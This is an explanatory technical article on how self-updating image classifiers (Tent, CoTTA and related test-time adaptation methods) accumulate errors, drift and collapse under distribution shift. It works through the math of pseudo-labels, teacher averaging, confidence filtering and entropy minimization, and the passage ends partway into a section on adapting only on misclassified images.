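# How self-updating classifiers accumulate errors under distribution shift

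## How a classifier updates itself on unlabelled data

An image classifier takes in an image and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as car, truck or bicycle. Engineers train it on images that people have labelled, which adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. The classifier's accuracy tends to drop when the images it is used on differ from the training images, a difference called distribution shift. One response is test-time adaptation, in which the classifier keeps updating its weights during use, using only the unlabelled images that arrive. Because these images have no labels, the training targets have to come from the classifier's own predictions, so a wrong prediction can alter the weights used to make the next one.

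A classifier for a fixed road camera may be trained on pictures of clear days, then have to classify images taken in fog, at dusk, in snow or through a film of dust on the lens. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) uses a surveillance camera as its example because the camera's lighting conditions recur daily. The source model is the classifier before any update, and the test stream is the sequence of unlabelled batches it receives. Adaptation is continual when updates carry over from one condition to the next.

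In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) set out the usual rules. The classifier has no access to its training images, receives each batch once, usually makes a single update per batch, and gets no signal when the weather changes. Only the appearance of the images changes, not the meaning of the classes, so a truck in fog is still a truck. The survey calls this covariate shift.

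### One update, step by step

A batch of, say, 200 foggy images arrives. For each image the network's last layer produces a raw score z for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for truck, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for bicycle, and so predicts a truck. The image has no label, so the training target must be computed from these three probabilities alone.

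It can take the top class and treat "truck" as if a person had written it. That is a hard pseudo-label. A soft pseudo-label keeps the whole distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as the target. Or the system can do without a label and lower the prediction entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy of this prediction is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if the three classes were equally probable, and 0 if one class had probability 1. An update that changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 lowers the entropy to 0.39. The entropy falls by the same amount even if the vehicle is really a car, because the calculation doesn't use the true class.

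Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation are closely related. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ_c q_c log p_c, where q is the target and p is the model's prediction. Replacing q with p gives the entropy of the prediction. To minimise this entropy, the gradient has to run through both copies of p. If the software holds the target constant, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − q, which is zero when q equals p, so the weights do not change.

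Then comes the gradient step:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇L(x_t; θ_t)

Here θ is the weights being trained, x_t is the current batch, L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The update does not use the true label. The updated weights then produce the predictions for the next batch, and therefore its targets.

### Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest form of the loop, with entropy as the only loss. In their tests, updating every weight never improved on the source model, so they updated only the normalization layers.

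Ioffe and Szegedy had introduced the layer in question in *Batch Normalization* (2015) as a way to speed up training; with it they matched the best ImageNet classifier of the time in 7% of the training steps. Inside a network an image becomes a stack of channels, each holding the responses to one feature. Batch normalization treats every channel x separately, in two stages:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, then y = γ x̂ + β

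The layer computes the normalization statistics, the mean μ and the variance σ², from data. Gradient descent learns the scale parameter γ and the shift parameter β. In ordinary use, μ and σ come from the training images. Fog can move a channel's values far from the training mean, and later layers then receive off-centre values.

Tent intervenes in both stages. It discards the stored statistics and computes new ones from each test batch, and it trains γ and β with one gradient step on the batch's average entropy. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model. The prediction goes out before the update, so a batch's gradient affects only the batches after it. (Other designs, including the one that Hoang and colleagues study, adapt on a batch first and predict afterwards.)

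Wang and colleagues observed that, on damaged images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right. Minimising entropy can therefore help, because confidence is, on average, a usable stand-in for correctness. They also noted that the entropy for a single image has a trivial minimum, where the class already ranked highest takes all the probability. To guard against this, they minimised entropy over a batch, since all its images share the same γ and β.

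In its first tests, Tent reached 44.0% error on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs, against 49.9% for new normalization statistics alone. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, at the worst level of damage, new statistics cut the source model's error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the statistics, which the layer computes afresh for every batch, and only three points came from the self-training that can carry errors forward. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found a similar split in a replication, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, with an average gain of 12.2 points from the statistics alone and 13.3 points from Tent.

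### CoTTA

A different group, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, kept the loop and changed where the target comes from. Their method, CoTTA, runs two copies of the network. The teacher supplies soft pseudo-labels and the student trains on them with the cross-entropy. After each step the teacher's weights θ′ move a little towards the student's weights θ:

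θ′_{t+1} = m θ′_t + (1 − m) θ_{t+1}

This makes the teacher an exponential moving average of past students. According to Maharana and colleagues, most methods set m to 0.999, so the teacher moves a thousandth of the way toward the student with each batch. After 750 batches, the length of a common test stream, the source weights still make up about 47% of the teacher (0.999^750 ≈ 0.47). One bad batch therefore barely changes the teacher, but an error that the student repeats for long enough does affect it.

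CoTTA has two more parts. When the source model has low confidence in the images, the teacher averages its predictions over randomly altered copies of them (32 copies in the CIFAR experiments, with changes such as colour, blur and noise). After every update, each student weight also has a 1% chance of returning to its source value. CoTTA restores weights this way because it trains all of them, which the Tent paper had found unworkable.

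Both designs are now used mainly as baselines. In the comparison by Maharana and colleagues, CoTTA has an error rate of 16.2% on the standard CIFAR-10 stream, and the best method on the same kind of convolutional network has 13.9%. That newer method also trains a student on a teacher's outputs.

### The corruption test sets

The damaged images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 types of corruption by algorithm to standard test photographs, each at five severities, for a total of 75 conditions. Several are relevant to the road camera. Gaussian noise imitates low light, frost imitates ice crystals on a lens, and other corruptions imitate fog, snow and changes in brightness. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 small images per condition in ten classes, and ImageNet-C has 50,000 in 1,000 classes. Experimenters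 have the true labels but use them only for scoring.

The first tests of Tent on these sets restarted from the source model for each corruption. To turn a set into one continuous stream, experimenters run the 15 corruptions one after another, usually at the highest severity, without resetting the model. CIFAR-10-C then becomes a stream of 150,000 images, or 750 batches of 200.

In their CoTTA experiments, Wang and colleagues compared Tent with and without a reset at every new corruption. Its average error was 18.6% with resets and 20.7% without. Carrying the updates over lowered the error on the second and third corruptions, but raised it on all but one of the corruptions from the fourth onwards. On brightness, Tent's error was 7.9% with resets and 12.2% without, so the accumulated updates made it worse than the source model, which had an error of 9.3%.

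Such a stream only roughly approximates footage from a camera. Its conditions switch abruptly, whereas day turns smoothly into night and dust builds up slowly, as *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) points out. The same photographs appear 15 times, with a different kind of damage each time. The standard protocol also shuffles them, so each batch contains a representative mix of classes, while a camera on a real road may record only trucks for ten minutes.

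### Four kinds of failure

Papers use the terms for these failures loosely. *CTTA-T* (2025), on text classifiers, writes "error accumulation (i.e., collapse)", and Hoang and colleagues use collapse and gradual degradation interchangeably. These terms cover at least four different problems, which are often indistinguishable on a curve of average accuracy.

An adapting model can be worse than the source model from the first batch, before any error accumulates. It can also start well and gradually lose accuracy, which is drift. One experiment in the CoTTA paper shows both. Wang and colleagues took a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene and ran it on scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, repeating the sequence ten times. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, where a higher score is better.

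| Score in fog | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| New normalization statistics only | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Tent, never reset | 69.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 |

By the tenth round the two adapted models have almost the same score, so that round alone doesn't show that they failed in different ways. Tent lost seven points over the ten rounds, while the statistics-only model was seven points down from the start and never got worse, because it carries nothing from one batch to the next.

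Failure from the first batch also explains a result from Guha Majumdar and Saha. Each of their three adaptation methods was less accurate than the source model on six or seven of the 75 CIFAR-10-C conditions, mostly mild brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The method that only recomputes statistics, without gradient updates, showed nearly the same pattern, so accumulated errors in the weights cannot be the main cause. The study also found no collapse over 256 batches of severe corruption without a reset.

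Collapse, in the narrower sense, is the stage at which accumulated errors cause a model to predict only a few classes for all inputs (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*). Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded the extreme case under entropy minimization, where the model predicted the same class for every image, so Tent's shared parameters are only a partial safeguard. Drift can lead to collapse but does not have to, since a model can become steadily less accurate and still spread its predictions over all the classes.

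Forgetting is the loss of an ability the source model had, and it may not show up in accuracy on the stream. A road camera's classifier that adapts through three months of snow might improve on snow every week while losing its ability to classify clear-day images, and nobody would notice until spring. Running the adapted model on images like the original training data tests for forgetting. *AcTTA* (2026) argues for making this test a primary diagnostic of adaptation methods, alongside accuracy on the stream.

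### Two definitions of collapse

Collapse has two competing published definitions. Press and colleagues call a model collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Hoang and colleagues call it collapsed when some set of classes keeps occurring in the stream but the probability that the model predicts any of them goes to zero.

An invented example shows how much these differ. In fog, the road camera records 80 cars, 15 trucks and 5 bicycles. Three versions of its classifier label the 100 images as follows, and the pattern stays the same for the rest of the stream.

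| | Labelled car | Labelled truck | Labelled bicycle | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 80 | 15 | 5 | |
| Source model | 53 | 30 | 17 | 60 |
| Adapted model A | 85 | 15 | 0 | 86 |
| Adapted model B | 50 | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Model A classifies 26 more images correctly than the source model but no longer predicts the bicycle class. It has therefore collapsed under the missing-class definition but not under the accuracy definition. Model B has collapsed only under the accuracy definition, because it gets ten more images wrong than the source model but still predicts every class about as often. Model A is the worse of the two for uses that depend on recognising bicycles.

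The accuracy definition is also weak because it depends on how good the source model was. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that the source model is about 1% accurate on CCC-Hard, the most difficult version of a long stream that Press and colleagues built from blended corruptions. An adapted model with 2% accuracy would not count as collapsed there. If the source model is 90% accurate, however, falling half a point below it counts as collapse. It is clearer to keep the word "collapse" for the loss of classes and to describe the other condition as falling below the source model.

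An operator of a live camera can't check either definition directly, because accuracy requires labels and the missing-class test requires knowing which classes are really on the road. The operator can see only the predicted class distribution, the share of images that the model assigns to each class. Lim and colleagues compute how concentrated each batch's predictions are and reset part of the network when the figure rises above its running average. But the figure would also rise on a night with only trucks on the road, even if every prediction were correct. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (October 2026) still reports collapse onto a few classes as a risk. It has the current model periodically re-classify a stored bank of entries and measures the largest share that any one class receives, which at least partly removes the effect of current traffic.

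## How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

If the classifier ranks class k highest for an image, the loss on the hard pseudo-label is L = −log p_k. Substituting the softmax formula for p_k gives

L = −z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to a score z_c is −1 if c is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_c. So

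∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y is the one-hot target, with 1 for class k and 0 for every other class. A gradient step moves the scores against this quantity. It raises the labelled class in proportion to 1 − p_k and lowers every other class in proportion to its probability. A wrong label at probability 0.6 therefore pushes as hard as a right one at 0.6.

### From one wrong label to the next

Suppose the road camera records a car in fog, and the classifier outputs 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for car and 0.1 for bicycle. The pseudo-label is "truck" and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The true label would have given (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), which moves the truck and car scores the opposite way. If one step changed the scores by the full gradient (real steps are much smaller), the probability of truck would rise from 0.60 to 0.74, and a second step on the same image would raise it to 0.81. Further steps would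 keep raising the truck score, by smaller amounts as 1 − p_k shrinks.

A camera rarely records the same image twice, so the error matters mainly through its effect on other images. In the network's last layer, the score for class c is z_c = w_c · h, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for the image and w_c holds the weights for that class. The gradient for w_c is (p_c − y_c) h. A step with learning rate α therefore changes the scores of a second image, with features h′, by

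Δz′_c = −α (p_c − y_c)(h · h′)

The dot product h · h′ is large when the two images have similar features and zero when they have none in common. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a second foggy car, with probabilities of 0.50 for car, 0.40 for truck and 0.10 for bicycle. Suppose also that the dot product of the two images' features is 80% of the first image's dot product with itself. The update on the first image then changes the second image's probabilities to 0.38 for car and 0.53 for truck. When the second image arrives, its pseudo-label will be "truck", and training on it will raise the probability of "truck" for other foggy cars.

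Tent trains the scale and shift parameters and keeps the last layer fixed. The network applies those parameters to every image, so the same reinforcement occurs, although the measure of overlap is more complicated.

Correct labels reinforce themselves in the same way. If the classifier had labelled the first car correctly, the update would have made it more confident in the correct label for the second. The effect on foggy cars as a group therefore depends on which labels dominate among images with similar features. Systematic mistakes add up more than scattered ones, which partly cancel out.

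In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that ImageNet classifiers made systematic mistakes on pictures in other styles. ResNet-50, a standard network, often labelled clip art and paintings "comic book", sketches "envelope" and infographics "website", so it was recognising the style instead of the object. On infographics, adaptation raised the error of their largest network from 77.9% to 94.3%. But adaptation can help even when the initial error is high. It reduced ResNet-50's error on the same infographics from 89.6% to 85.1%, and entropy minimization can still help when experimenters remove the images that the model initially gets right.

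### Why soft labels need another source of signal

A model that trains on its own unchanged soft outputs gets a zero gradient. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) make the more general point in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a model's current weights already minimise the loss on its own soft labels, however much data there is. This is because the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target q plus a measure of the distance from q to the prediction p, which is never negative and is zero at the current weights, where p equals q.

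Something therefore has to make the target differ from the prediction. Sharpening does this by dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), which gives a gradient of (−0.21, 0.13, 0.08). Hard labels are the limit as the temperature goes to zero. Augmentation gives the teacher and the student differently altered copies of an image, so their outputs differ. A lagging teacher's outputs also differ from the student's because its weights are older.

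Sharpening favours the class the model already ranks first, whether or not that class is right. Augmentation and lag produce a signal from disagreement between two versions of the same model, and neither version has been given the true label.

Kumar and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on handwritten digits rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees. The source model's accuracy on the most rotated digits was 31.9%. Gradual self-training raised it to 83.8% with hard labels but only to 44.1% with soft ones. The difference was much smaller on school portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the model classified by gender: accuracy was 82.6% with hard labels and 80.1% with soft ones. Soft labels beat the source model in both cases, although the theory predicts no change. A likely reason is dropout, which switches off random units during training, making the student's outputs differ from the stored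 targets.

### Confirmation bias

Researchers call this self-reinforcement confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They used the term in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, before adopting it in test-time adaptation. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, applied it to a model that generates its own targets. If those targets carry too much weight in the loss, deviating from them increases the loss more than misclassifying the labelled images does, and the model stops learning anything new.

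Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, defined the bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicts. They also measured it. After each pass through the data they took the M images that the network got wrong and computed

r = −(1/M) Σ_m (1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x_m)

where C is the number of classes. This is the cross-entropy between an evenly spread prediction and the network's actual one, and it rises with certainty. With ten classes, an even prediction gives r = 2.30, while 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others gives 4.15. The measure rose sharply during training with plain pseudo-labels.

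They then tried two remedies on CIFAR-10. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident. The second put at least 16 labelled images into every batch of 100, which would otherwise hold about one because only 500 images were labelled in total.

| Error on held-out images (%) | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4 | 11.4 |
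| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

r is an incomplete measure of confirmation bias. It doesn't account for how many images the network gets wrong, and it would also rise if the network became more confident in all its predictions. The table is stronger evidence that a shortage of true labels lets the bias grow. The runs with at least 16 labelled images per batch used the same 500 labelled images as the other runs, but the network trained on them more often.

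*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels once training has converged. Extra pseudo-labels helped more when added early in training, which suggests that much of the overfitting happens at the start.

Test-time adaptation lacks the true labels that limited bias in these models. But it usually processes each image only once, so the model has less chance to memorise a single wrong label, and the bias has to build up across similar images.

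### The moving-average teacher

In CoTTA, Wang and colleagues tried to limit error accumulation with a moving-average teacher, because averaged weights often give more accurate predictions than the latest ones. Tarvainen and Valpola had invented this teacher for training with some true labels. They set the averaging factor to 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later, so that the student's inaccurate first weights would soon count for little in the average. In test-time adaptation, by contrast, the first weights come from a source model trained on true labels, and the accuracy of the later weights is less certain.

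Let β be the averaging factor (the m of the CoTTA formula, unrelated to a normalization layer's shift parameter), θ_0 the source weights and θ_i the student's weights after i updates. Applying the CoTTA formula n times gives

θ′_n = βⁿ θ_0 + (1 − β) Σ_{i=1..n} β^{n−i} θ_i

The source term halves every ln 2 / (−ln β) updates, which is about 693 updates at β = 0.999 and 6,931 at β = 0.9999. With batches of 64, one pass through the 150,000 images of the CIFAR-10-C stream takes about 2,350 updates. After one pass, the source term is at 10% of its initial value for β = 0.999 and 79% for β = 0.9999. After 20 passes, it is effectively zero for β = 0.999 and about 1% for β = 0.9999.

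These percentages exaggerate the loss of the source model, because the student also started from θ_0. Let u_j be the student's j-th update, so that θ_i = θ_0 + u_1 + … + u_i. Leaving aside CoTTA's random restoration of weights, substitution gives

θ′_n = θ_0 + Σ_{j=1..n} (1 − β^{n−j+1}) u_j

The teacher is the source model plus every update the student has made, with each update phased in gradually. At β = 0.999, an update reaches half its full effect after 693 batches. If the student's updates cancelled out, the teacher would stay near the source model no matter how small βⁿ became. But if wrong labels keep pushing the student in the same direction, the teacher follows about 1,000 updates behind. A larger β lengthens this delay but doesn't remove the error.

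### Replacing it with a frozen teacher

Setting β to 1 keeps the teacher at its source weights. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (September 2026), Sójka, Masana and colleagues compared this frozen teacher with the usual one at β = 0.999. They first stripped two methods down to their losses. CoTTA's consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's prediction for an altered copy of the image. AdaContrast's contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images.

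The source model was a ResNet-50, and both teacher and student recomputed their normalization statistics for every batch. The three streams were one pass through ImageNet-C, 20 passes through ImageNet-C, and CCC, a stream of blended corruptions created by Press and colleagues, which in this experiment had 7.5 million images and no repeats.

| Student accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
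|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, moving-average teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, moving-average teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The choice of teacher makes little difference after a single pass, but after 20 passes it determines whether the consistency student is more or less accurate than the source model. Accuracy under the moving-average teacher began to fall after the second or third pass, so the standard single-pass test would not have shown most of the decline.

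The paper's main comparison shows how much the students learned, which the table does not. A baseline that only recomputes normalization statistics, without training, scores 31.4% on repeated ImageNet-C and 27.3% on CCC. The student trained with a frozen teacher and the consistency loss is stable, but its training adds no accuracy beyond that baseline. The contrastive student does learn, finishing about five points above the baseline on both benchmarks.

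Earlier work had found that updating the teacher helped. In short runs on ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues measured error relative to an older network's, and got 54.0 with a teacher that was never updated and 49.2 with one that copied the student after every step. Their methods also collapsed after enough passes through the data, and they chose when to stop by testing on other corruptions.

### Where freezing costs accuracy

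Sójka and colleagues also froze the teacher in four complete methods. With batches of 64, average accuracy over five test sets rose by 2.4 to 12.2 points, depending on the method. CoTTA gained the least, and its results vary widely. All the test sets below except CCC are repeated 20 times. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and DomainNet-126 contains pictures in several styles.

| CoTTA accuracy (%) | Moving-average teacher | Frozen teacher | New statistics only |
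|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.0 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 52.8 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 50.5 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| DomainNet-126 | 45.6 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| CCC | 8.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on repeated ImageNet-C and 11.0 on ImageNet-R. CoTTA's accuracy is 36.8% on a single pass of ImageNet-C, so it kept improving over the repetitions when its teacher was a moving average. Randomly restoring source weights doesn't explain the improvement, since CoTTA scored 53.5% without restoration. Batch size matters far more than restoration. With batches of 10, accuracy on the same images fell to 3.8% with the moving-average teacher and reached 27.6% with the frozen one.

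### Testing the noise argument

Sójka and colleagues explain the failures by splitting each student update into two parts:

θ_n = θ_{n−1} + d_n + ε_n

Here d_n is the step that true labels would have produced, and ε_n is the rest, which they attribute to wrong pseudo-labels. A moving-average teacher absorbs the accumulated ε and then supplies worse targets, which make the next ε larger. A frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but the student's errors cannot make them worse.

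The results for different values of β fit this argument. If updating the teacher more slowly postpones the damage, accuracy should rise with β. On repeated ImageNet-C, AdaContrast's accuracy rises steadily from 1.2% at β = 0.9 to 18.8% at 0.999 and 40.4% with a frozen teacher. A longer CoTTA run also fits, since a teacher with β = 0.9999 beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell behind it over 100.

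The split into d and ε does not explain how good a teacher will be at any given time, because it holds for any update and gives no reason why ε should outweigh d. For CoTTA on repeated ImageNet-C, d evidently outweighed ε for at least 20 passes, and the best of the tested values was β = 0.9995, at 55.1%. The researchers also let CoTTA's teacher move for one pass and then froze it. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 45.0%, against 35.4% for a teacher frozen from the start, so the first pass had improved the teacher. On DomainNet-126, the same change lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. The researchers expect CoTTA to fail eventually even on ImageNet-C, because the share of images that the source model gets right and the adapted model gets wrong keeps rising.

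The contrastive loss uses no pseudo-labels, yet its student still fell from 35.5% to 22.1% with a moving teacher. The feedback must therefore run through the teacher's features as well as its labels, so the term "wrong pseudo-labels" covers only part of the noise.

Freezing the teacher prevents the student's errors from feeding back into it, but the student can still get worse. At ten times the usual learning rate, CoTTA with a frozen teacher scored 51.9% on repeated CIFAR-10-C, and at fifty times it scored 41.4%. Both are below the source model's 56.5%. The student can still learn the frozen teacher's mistakes, or take steps so large that they damage its features.

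### Filtering by confidence

Discarding the labels that look least reliable can also limit the damage. With a confidence filter, the classifier trains on an image only if the highest probability in the image's pseudo-label exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.8, the foggy car, which the classifier gave a 0.6 probability of being a truck, would produce no update.

A fixed confidence threshold works poorly when conditions change. When snow arrives and the model's confidence drops, a threshold of 0.9 may reject nearly every image just when adaptation is most needed. When confidence is high, the same threshold may accept nearly every image. In *Less is More*, Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2024) therefore made the threshold follow the model's average confidence, with separate values for each class. It starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so it is 0.1 for ten classes. The highest of ten probabilities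 cannot be below 0.1, so the filter accepts practically everything at first and becomes stricter as confidence grows. In their tests, thresholds that tracked confidence did better than fixed ones.

The gain from filtering can be small. Using ordinary hard labels on ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found a relative error of 53.8 with no threshold, 51.9 with a threshold of 0.5 and 52.4 with a threshold of 0.9. They reduced the error to 49.7 with no threshold by using a different loss, (1 − p_k^q)/q, where q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the usual p − y multiplied by p_k^q, so uncertain labels have less influence but are still used. Adding a threshold of 0.9 to this loss raised the error to 51.8, because the filter also discards correct labels.

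Filtering by confidence depends on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones, and self-training weakens that relationship. Rusak and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the most severely corrupted images, it rose from 2.9% before adaptation to 18.7% after, with large differences between types of corruption. If a model is overconfident by 18.7 percentage points on images where its confidence is 95%, about 24 in 100 of its labels are wrong, compared with 5 in 100 for a well-calibrated model, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts them all.

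Training can also push a wrong label over the confidence threshold. At a probability of 0.6, the foggy car's label falls below a threshold of 0.8, but training on similar images that passed can raise the probability of the same wrong label above 0.8 for later foggy cars. A threshold that follows average confidence also rises, but it is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't provide an independent check on them.

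When a separate teacher supplies the labels, its confident mistakes can produce large gradients. If the teacher wrongly gives truck a probability of 0.95 and the student, looking at an altered copy of the image, gives it 0.5, a hard label produces a gradient of −0.5 on the truck score. That is ten times the gradient if the student had also given truck 0.95. Raising the confidence threshold does not help when the wrong labels are the most confident ones in the batch. If 80 correct labels have a confidence of 0.85 and 20 wrong ones have 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the wrong ones.

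## Why minimizing entropy can end in one answer for every input

Suppose the road camera's classifier gives truck a probability of 1 for every image it receives, including bicycles and empty road. The entropy of each prediction is −1 × log 1 = 0, since classes with zero probability contribute nothing. Entropy cannot be negative, so no classifier can score better on Tent's loss. A perfect classifier that always gave the right class a probability of 1 would have the same score. Averaging over a batch doesn't help, because the average of zeros is zero. (With finite scores the softmax never quite reaches 1, so training can only approach either solution.)

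Entropy can also fall on images that have no right answer. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) adapted networks first on pure random noise and then on foggy photographs. The accuracy of CETA, an entropy-based method, dropped from 67.3% to 27.2% after enough noise.

Giving the same answer for every input minimises the loss, but gradient descent won't necessarily reach that solution. Tent starts from a trained model and often improves it, so the outcome depends on the direction of the gradient steps.

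### The entropy gradient

The derivative of H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c with respect to a probability p_c is −(log p_c + 1). Changing the score z_k changes every probability, by

∂p_c/∂z_k = p_c (δ_ck − p_k)

where δ_ck is 1 if c = k and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_c p_c (log p_c + 1)

The sum at the end equals 1 − H, so

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

A descent step changes z_k in proportion to p_k (log p_k + H), so z_k rises exactly when p_k is greater than e^(−H). The number e^H is an effective count of the classes the prediction is spread over. It is 1 for a certain prediction and C for an even spread over C classes, so z_k rises when the probability of class k is more than one divided by that count.

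For the earlier prediction of 0.7 truck, 0.2 car and 0.1 bicycle, the threshold is 0.45. Truck gets a push of +0.31, car −0.16 and bicycle −0.15, which is close to the effect of a hard pseudo-label. But if the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.39 and both truck and car rise, whereas a hard pseudo-label would raise only one of them.

With two classes at p = (0.6, 0.4), the entropy is 0.673 and the threshold 0.510. The first class gets a push of 0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.673) = 0.097 and the second gets −0.097. For two classes the formula reduces to

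push = p (1 − p) m

where m = z_1 − z_2 is the margin between the scores, here 0.405. The push is zero at m = 0, where the model is undecided. It is also close to zero at large margins, because 1 − p shrinks much faster than m grows. It peaks where m tanh(m/2) = 1, at a margin of about 1.54.

| Probability of the top class | Margin | Push from entropy | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
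| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call this fading "reward collapse" and consider it a flaw, since the model's most confident predictions are usually its most reliable. On single ImageNet-C corruptions, rescaling the gradient to counter the fading raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.7% for a ResNet-50, but only from 53.1% to 54.0% for ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. A different change, which pushes against classes that the model already predicts often, brought the ResNet-50 to 44.4% and ViT-Base to 58.1%. For the transformer at least, the fading seems to matter less than the tendency to favour certain classes.

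### Two shortcuts

A classifier can lower entropy by scaling up all its scores. Doubling them is the same as sharpening at a temperature of 0.5, and cuts the entropy of the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from 0.80 to 0.35. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the classifier becomes more confident but no more accurate.

The other shortcut is to move every image toward the same class. Entropy minimization can do this because the images share parameters, even though the gradient pushes each image toward the class the model already favours for it.

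Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, giving five trucks a margin of +1 and five cars a margin of −1, and its only trainable parameter is a number b added to every margin. At b = 0, the pushes from the two groups cancel. Now suppose a batch happens to move b to 0.1. The truck margins become 1.1 and the car margins −0.9, and the formula gives a push of 0.206 for each truck and 0.185 for each car. Because the trucks push harder, b rises, which widens the difference. Eventually the car margins pass zero, so the classifier labels all ten images "truck" and all ten push b upward.

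If the margins start at +3 and −3, the same accident makes each truck push with 0.128 and each car with 0.143, so b moves back toward zero instead. The group whose margins grow pushes harder if those margins are below the peak at 1.54, and less hard if they are above it. So in this toy model, the uncertain classifier collapses after a small disturbance and the confident one recovers, although both start with every label right.

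A real network has thousands of trainable scale and shift parameters, which affect the scores less directly. But Chen and colleagues measured both shortcuts during a Tent run that collapsed, on snow at the highest severity. The network was a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image instead of across the batch. The length of the score vector and a measure of dominance both grew rapidly. Dominance is the length of the average score vector divided by the length of the individual ones, and it approaches 1 as all images receive the same scores.

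The growth in scores contradicts the argument in *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) that inflated scores are not the problem in most test-time adaptation because the last layer stays fixed. The layers before it can still produce larger features, which a fixed last layer turns into larger scores. Inflation alone cannot explain the lost accuracy, though, because it doesn't change which class scores highest.

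### Adapting only on misclassified images

Wang and colleagues justified Tent by observing that confident predictions are more often right. This suggests that correctly classified images drive the improvement and misclassified ones hinder it. Press and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the correctly classified images.

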